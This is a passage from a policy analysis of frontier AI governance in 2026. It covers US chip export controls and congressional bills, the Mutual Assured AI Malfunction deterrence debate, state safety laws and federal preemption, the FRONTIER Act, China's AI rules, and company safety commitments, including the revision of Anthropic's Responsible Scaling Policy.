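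On 16 November 2026, the administration released a rule to address the practice, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers linked data centres as well as single sites, and intermediaries who pass the access on.

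Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the centre will not tell them, the government presumes the suppliers know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also requires permission if an operator later starts using installed chips to serve a restricted customer above the limit. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, although American companies there are exempt if they report regularly.

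The rule targets the largest rented clusters, so Chinese companies can still train capable models abroad. On the figures in MIRI's draft, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's proposed threshold for a ban on training. They could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about seven weeks. Officials will also judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a larger cluster needs approval but is not banned. If the 880,000 chips approved for China were all H200s, they would be enough for more than a thousand clusters at the limit.

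### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December.

| Bill | What it would do | Limits and open points |
|---|---|---|
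| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips | Accounts differ on how long the ban would last |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Chip companies have questioned whether tracking is technically feasible |
| Match Act | Further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China | The United States would negotiate with allies before imposing controls on their companies |

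Lau and colleagues describe a revised Overwatch Act with a permanent ban, whereas Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December, but the bills' chances are good because Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. A year earlier, however, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

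It is hard to tell how well four years of chip export controls have worked. China may be only months behind, in which case the controls have not produced the comfortable lead that the safety argument depends on, but without them it might have caught up already. The controls may have slowed China even though some chips were smuggled in. To measure their effect, we would need to know how many chips got through and what Chinese developers would otherwise have bought.

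### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to do more than withhold chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the others from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. The argument runs roughly as follows:

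1. A state that alone controls superintelligence could overpower every other state, and one that loses control of it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals can see such a project coming.
3. They can disrupt it, by covert means, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical attacks.
4. Each state expects its rivals to do so and therefore holds back.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. MAIM instead relies on preemption, with the rival acting before the project succeeds. Its basic form needs no treaty, since states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks.

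Wildeford and Delaney doubt the first premise, because a country only months ahead may never gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A rival only has to fear this for deterrence to begin, so Hendrycks and Khoja do not need to prove that it will happen. AI companies give rivals reason to fear it by openly planning for it.

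#### Can rivals see it coming?

States can probably see large data centres, but they have much more difficulty telling what the chips inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could destabilise the rivalry. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point to the danger that a state will attack too early on poor intelligence.

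An invented example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has begun a bid for dominance. Intelligence analysts would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was no bid. Half of their alarms would be false, even though they were usually right.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging states to open their projects to each other. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that a state acting alone could solve it, because the openness they recommend requires the rival's cooperation.

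#### Can they disrupt it, and would that deter anyone?

For now, disruption looks possible because frontier projects depend on huge, conspicuous data centres, weakly protected laboratories and a fragile supply of chips. But developers could strengthen their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think such thorough protection would take time and money away from research and warn rivals of the state's intentions. Those drawbacks could delay the problem, but a state that accepted slower research would leave its rivals to choose between a military strike and giving up.

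A state that can disrupt another state's project may still fail to deter it. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 100 and sabotage would stop the project 80 percent of the time. If the state loses nothing beyond the project, going ahead is worth 20 on average before construction costs, while stopping is worth nothing. For stopping to be the better choice, the state would have to lose more than 25 in addition to the project when sabotage succeeds.

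Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. They argue that threats against the most dangerous methods would push developers towards safer ones, and that escalating pressure would make it harder to carry on. This lower aim makes the proposal more plausible, but making a race somewhat safer falls far short of preventing it.

Attribution, the ability to identify an attacker, is also disputed. Wildeford and Delaney consider it a weakness of MAIM that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whoever carried it out. They are right about the damage, but they also want to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning fails if the rival blames an accident or the wrong country.

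#### Escalation and red lines

*Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence risks military escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power, and propose a series of responses that starts with mild ones and escalates. They cite American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme as an analogy. A year later the United States had gone to war with Iran, so the example does little to ease concerns about escalation. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

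A ladder of responses works best if both sides know what triggers it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had better information.

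They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But everyone would notice if a power grid failed, whereas AI systems are taking over AI research gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about when the research had become fully autonomous.

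Finally, leaders would have to care enough to act. Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments have the foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare for such conflicts as part of their job. That suggests the means will exist, but a president would still have to order an attack on another nuclear power over something that had not yet happened. MAIM is a useful warning about what frightened governments might do. But the most convincing version of it as a plan for keeping the peace includes transparency and verification, which require the kind of agreement MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

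### What acting alone still requires

Export controls also depend on other countries' cooperation. The United States can put legal pressure on the Dutch toolmaker ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron, but it would rather have their governments' support. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has an economic reason to resist new limits. Such interests have softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest would allow it with American permission. Washington also needs help from countries that host data centres. Malaysia, for example, has promised to tell its operators not to serve Megaspeed or the other companies that Washington listed alongside it.

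A state acting alone still has to enforce its rules at home. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

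The president also has to want the controls to last. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, which closed an obvious way round the list. Within two months, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China has leverage because it can cut exports of the rare earths that American industry needs. Domestic politics can weaken the controls too. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation no court has tested. Trump then lobbied the company's board, which brought Huang back after 11 days.

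Export controls, like the 2023 executive order on AI, are accessible but not very stable, because a president can impose them or bargain them away without a vote. A law would make them more stable, though it would still depend on the executive to enforce it.

### Whether denial makes a later agreement harder

China objects that chip controls undermine cooperation, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new American curbs as a test of a fragile détente. So far the damage is limited. Washington released the rule on overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two still promised more cooperation on AI. But accepting a limit on training would be much harder for Beijing than promising to talk, because it would have to trust that Washington did not simply want to keep China behind.

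The game from the first section shows why the effect could go either way. Suppose a shortage of chips lowers China's payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3 and changes nothing else. For China, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which it does better to show restraint if it is confident enough that the United States will too. The controls remove China's temptation to race, but they may also destroy that confidence. They could also make the United States less willing to stop by raising its payoff from racing alone, since a weakened rival is easier to beat.

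In the longer term, the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage, and a later agreement will have to cover factories that no American ally supplies. The controls may therefore be most useful in negotiations while China still needs foreign technology. A president could offer to relax them in return for limits on frontier training that inspectors can check.

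That offer gives Beijing little reason to show restraint if it expects to get the chips anyway in exchange for rare earths or lower tariffs. If Congress passes the defence package, Beijing will be less likely to expect this. But the president will have less freedom to trade chips for restraint, and may have to persuade Congress to change the law before making the offer.

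## National and state laws under a divided legislature

A government can regulate companies in its own territory without any other country's agreement. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so a strict US law could achieve much of what a treaty would, without requiring anyone to trust the Chinese government. Congress has not passed such a law. Supporters of domestic law argue that the 50 states can legislate while Congress is deadlocked, and that a few of them are large enough for their laws to have a significant effect.

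A state bill usually needs the approval of two chambers and a governor, and the same party often controls all three. This makes state bills easier to pass than federal ones, but they can still be blocked at several points. Since 2024, sponsors of state AI bills have repeatedly given up their strongest provisions to avoid this.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047. It would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. Before the final votes, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. These concessions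 won guarded approval from Anthropic but not from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large and expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Two thirds of each chamber could have overridden him, but California's legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, so one-party control does not necessarily remove veto points.

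Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue |
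| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first serious violation, 30 percent for later ones | $1 million per violation |
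| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and some Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi | Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce |

For a model that used $1 billion of compute, the highest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The change in the main duty matters more. A court could have ruled under SB 1047 that a developer's precautions were inadequate, but under SB 53 it asks whether the developer published a plan and kept to it, so a company that follows a weak plan is complying with the law.

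Wiener gained a law, SB 53, that took effect in January 2026, after a year in which California had no such rule. It also requires large developers to give California summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This is useful because a model can cause harm before a company releases it, as the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026 showed.

### New York, Illinois and California's other laws

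New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

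Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which adds independent audits, in May 2026. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. With an auditor, the public no longer has to take a company's word that it follows its own framework, though the framework itself may still be too weak.

Two more California laws, both on transparency, take effect in 2026. AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and SB 942 covers watermarks on AI-generated material, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither does much about loss of control or weapons, but both add to the duties that companies complain about when they ask for a single national rule.

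In these three states, governors accepted disclosure rules but refused rules that could keep a model off the market. None of the state laws is decisive government action as defined at the start, but they may make such action easier later, because regulators cannot restrict dangerous models until they know which models are dangerous.

### How one state's law can apply nationwide

Within the United States, California has an influence much like the Brussels Effect. The political scientist David Vogel called it the "California effect", and its most famous example is the state's limits on car exhaust. When an AI company publishes a safety framework online for Californians, people everywhere else can read it too.

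Other governments can also copy the text, which saves them the work of drafting and reassures companies that they will face familiar duties. New York did this with California's SB 53. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, used the same threshold in his bill.

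This influence has three serious limits. The first is that a state has little power over foreign developers. It can regulate a Chinese company that sells to its residents, but it cannot control chip exports, negotiate with the Chinese government or stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

The penalties are also weak. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. For a firm that size, the threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

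The federal government can challenge state laws in court or override them by statute. One argument in court is that the Constitution reserves the regulation of trade between states to Congress. In 2023, the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by letting California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Companies and the Trump administration have therefore looked to federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

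### The fight over preemption

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them in the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, senators of both parties were unwilling to block state laws without offering federal protection in exchange.

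The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme. It cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state ones, but a president's order does so only if the Constitution or a statute gives him that authority. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

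The White House can act as an additional veto point in a Republican state legislature, even without legal authority there. Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state's Republican senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

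Colorado also scaled back its AI Act of 2024, which mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. We cannot tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, since the original law also had critics inside Colorado.

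In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", acknowledging that lasting preemption requires a statute. In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another alternative to a statute. It sought comment on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, a question no court has settled.

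#### Conflicting rules and congressional inaction

Industry argues that companies operating nationwide cannot comply with 50 sets of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example that some state laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that some small businesses would have to leave states where compliance was too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

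His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

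These arguments are stronger against AI law in general than against frontier safety law. Most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. California's and New York's frontier laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so those duties don't apply to small businesses. The two laws are also very similar, because New York copied California's. A developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another can send both reports within 72 hours. The complaint would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

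In defense of the states, Fiefia told the same panel that they had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that each state can test an approach for others to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. That division would concede a good deal to industry on frontier AI, but only if Congress passes a law. If Congress displaced state rules before writing federal ones, no rules would be in force in the meantime.

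### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill began as an attempted bargain. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

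The bill drew immediate criticism. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state measures struck down. Fiefia, who signed the letter, has since said of a three-year preemption that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

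Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a press release on Capitol Releases presents as narrowing the preemption in response to feedback. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
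| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, over three years | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

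The verifier for the largest companies fills the gap left by SB 53 by assessing whether a company's framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. But safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify considerable danger by forecasting enormous benefits.

Fines for breaking the reporting and verification rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or 1.8 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

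The bill would also restore a power that the governors had rejected even in weaker forms. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new written finding. Keeping a model shut down for a year would therefore take at least four findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

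This would be decisive government action, although each order would be temporary and apply to particular models. It would still depend on the president's political will, because the president can dismiss the Secretary at will. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A later president who wanted to move faster, or to impose a lasting halt on that ground, would need another law.

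Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a company could match a model at today's threshold with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, and it would have no duties under the Act.

#### From ceiling to floor

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it has in mind. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors argue on Rep. Jay Obernolte's office website that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

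On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline of a redraft that turns this into floor preemption, which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. An invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10 makes the difference clear. Suppose that the federal law is a 5:

| State law now | With a federal ceiling of 5 | With a federal floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no law) | 5 | 5 |
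| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |

Residents of the first two states gain either way. A ceiling weakens the rules in the third state, while a floor keeps them in place and lets any state adopt stricter rules later. Real laws are harder to rank. If one requires yearly audits by a firm the company chooses, and the other requires audits every two years by a firm the state chooses, a judge may have to decide which protects people more.

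The redraft would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. But Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without him. His reluctance makes sense given what each side was getting from the original bargain. The values below are invented, and having no federal law counts as zero for everyone.

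| | Value to safety advocates | Value to industry and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties with a ceiling | 3 for the duties, −2 for lost state powers: 1 | −3 for the duties, 5 for uniform rules: 2 |
| Federal duties with a floor | 3 for the duties: 3 | −3 for the duties, 1 for a common minimum: −2 |

Both sides gain from the first version, but industry would prefer no law to the second, so the redraft may please a Democratic House and fail at every later stage. More state laws could change these numbers. If six more states adopt demanding and incompatible rules, industry would be worse off without a federal law and would have more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules. Safety advocates would also have more state protections to lose under a federal ceiling.

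Some companies may already value even a common minimum more highly than the table assumes, since it would bind less careful competitors.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An exit poll suggests that AI influenced many voters. When the new Congress takes over in January, bills the old one has not passed will lapse. The FRONTIER Act was still before committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

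Democrats can pass a bill in the House without a single Republican. Their difficulties start in the Senate.

| What Democrats want to do | Votes or consent needed | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a company or department | A majority on a committee | Nothing |
| Pass a bill in the House | A simple majority | Nothing |
| End debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate | 60 of 100 senators | 4 votes |
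| Make the bill law | The president's signature | Trump's agreement |
| Override a veto | Two thirds of each chamber: 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote | Up to 31 representatives and 11 senators |

The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a majority of senators could abolish, but the president could still veto bills. "I have the power of the veto," Trump told reporters the day after the election, according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. He has preferred voluntary arrangements, including the September accord with technology companies and a June order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

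From January, Democrats will chair every committee, and the committees can investigate by demanding documents and testimony without the consent of the Senate minority or the president. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, Nvidia and the government's decisions on chip exports. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents. A committee could, for example, compare a company's internal records with the incident reports it filed in California.

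Committees have more power over companies than over the administration. An official may ignore a subpoena and claim that the president's communications are confidential. The House can hold that official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit can take years. A company that needs customers and investors has more to lose by refusing publicly. A committee cannot use a hearing to order anyone to change a model, but it can bring out facts and may build support for a later law.

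Democrats also disagree about how to organise their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. If several committees claim authority over a bill, it can stall before Republicans have a chance to oppose it.

Some legislation may pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees opportunities where both parties share a concern. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed letting people sue over hacking by AI agents. In the old Senate, a bill that includes protections against higher electricity costs from data centres advanced by 73 votes to 25. A new cross-party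 House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members.

More drastic proposals are much less likely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems, a provision already in SB 1047. Wiener won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards in federal law, but he will need the consent of a president who is far more hostile to such rules than Newsom was.

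Congress can sometimes get a president to accept a measure he might otherwise reject by attaching it to a bill he needs, as its leaders are doing with chip exports and the annual defence package. It could pass a short rule on incident reporting the same way. The tactic is less suited to a whole regulatory system, because opponents would have many more provisions to attack. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year, although Schruers expected some federal progress.

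The election also made more state AI laws likely. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Democratic governors may still veto strict bills, as Newsom did, but legislators can now base disclosure and audit bills on tested examples.

### China's choices

In China, no opposition party can block a rule that the Communist Party leadership wants, and companies cannot expect a court to strike it down. As a result, China has regulated AI earlier and more often than the United States. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic images and voices in 2023, and those on generative AI later that year. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content.

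The generative AI rules show that the government cares most about AI's influence on the public. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and generated content must reflect "core socialist values". The rules exempt research on systems that the public cannot use, so they do not cover the development and internal testing that most worry people concerned about loss of control. They also do not limit how capable a model may become.

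A government that faces few veto points can tighten or loosen its rules more easily. The first draft of the generative AI rules, published in April 2023, required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate. By July, after objections from industry and a slowdown in the economy, the government had softened this to require only that companies take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The government also included a broader AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, with no rival party or hostile chamber to block the change.

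## Companies, auditors, insurers and employees

Only a few companies build frontier AI, so their decisions could reduce the risk without a treaty or a new law. Supporters of this route would govern developers through public promises, outside inspection, lawsuits, insurance contracts and pressure from staff while governments stall. A chief executive can stop a training run within a day without government approval, but can restart it just as quickly.

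### Promises and compliance

A developer's main promise is its safety framework, which lists the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current precautions and the safeguards required at each of these capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise that once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it will block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it. These if-then promises are easy to adopt because they require little of the company until a model reaches a threshold. The company then has to recognise that the model has crossed it and accept a delay if the safeguards aren't ready.

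The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit centre on safety frameworks, but the most detailed evidence on compliance concerns an earlier set. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary public commitments, which no law enforces, from 15 companies, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

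| What the score covers | Average |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies, all indicators | 53% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 74% |
| The ten other companies | 41% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with governments | 13% |

OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. One passage in the paper gives an average of 22.9 percent for protecting weights, but the companies' individual scores are too low to produce it. The score for marking AI content is high partly because companies that make no sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent.

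A company can score low without breaking its promise, because the scores count only published proof. A developer may guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to say how. Other scores are generous, such as the credit Meta got for protecting children because it works with Thorn, an organisation that fights child abuse, even though encryption on Meta's platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies do. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but they would probably do that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them.

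The Seoul commitments are harder to grade. Each company writes its own framework, so it can keep its word by promising very little.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not provide the protection a model required (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). This was the strongest promise any leading developer had made, and a good test of whether such promises last.

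Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause training or delay releases. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself. It also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

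Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high. A laboratory trial would give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time one is finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result does not persuade them. It also thought that it might be unable to meet its highest levels of protection alone. RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

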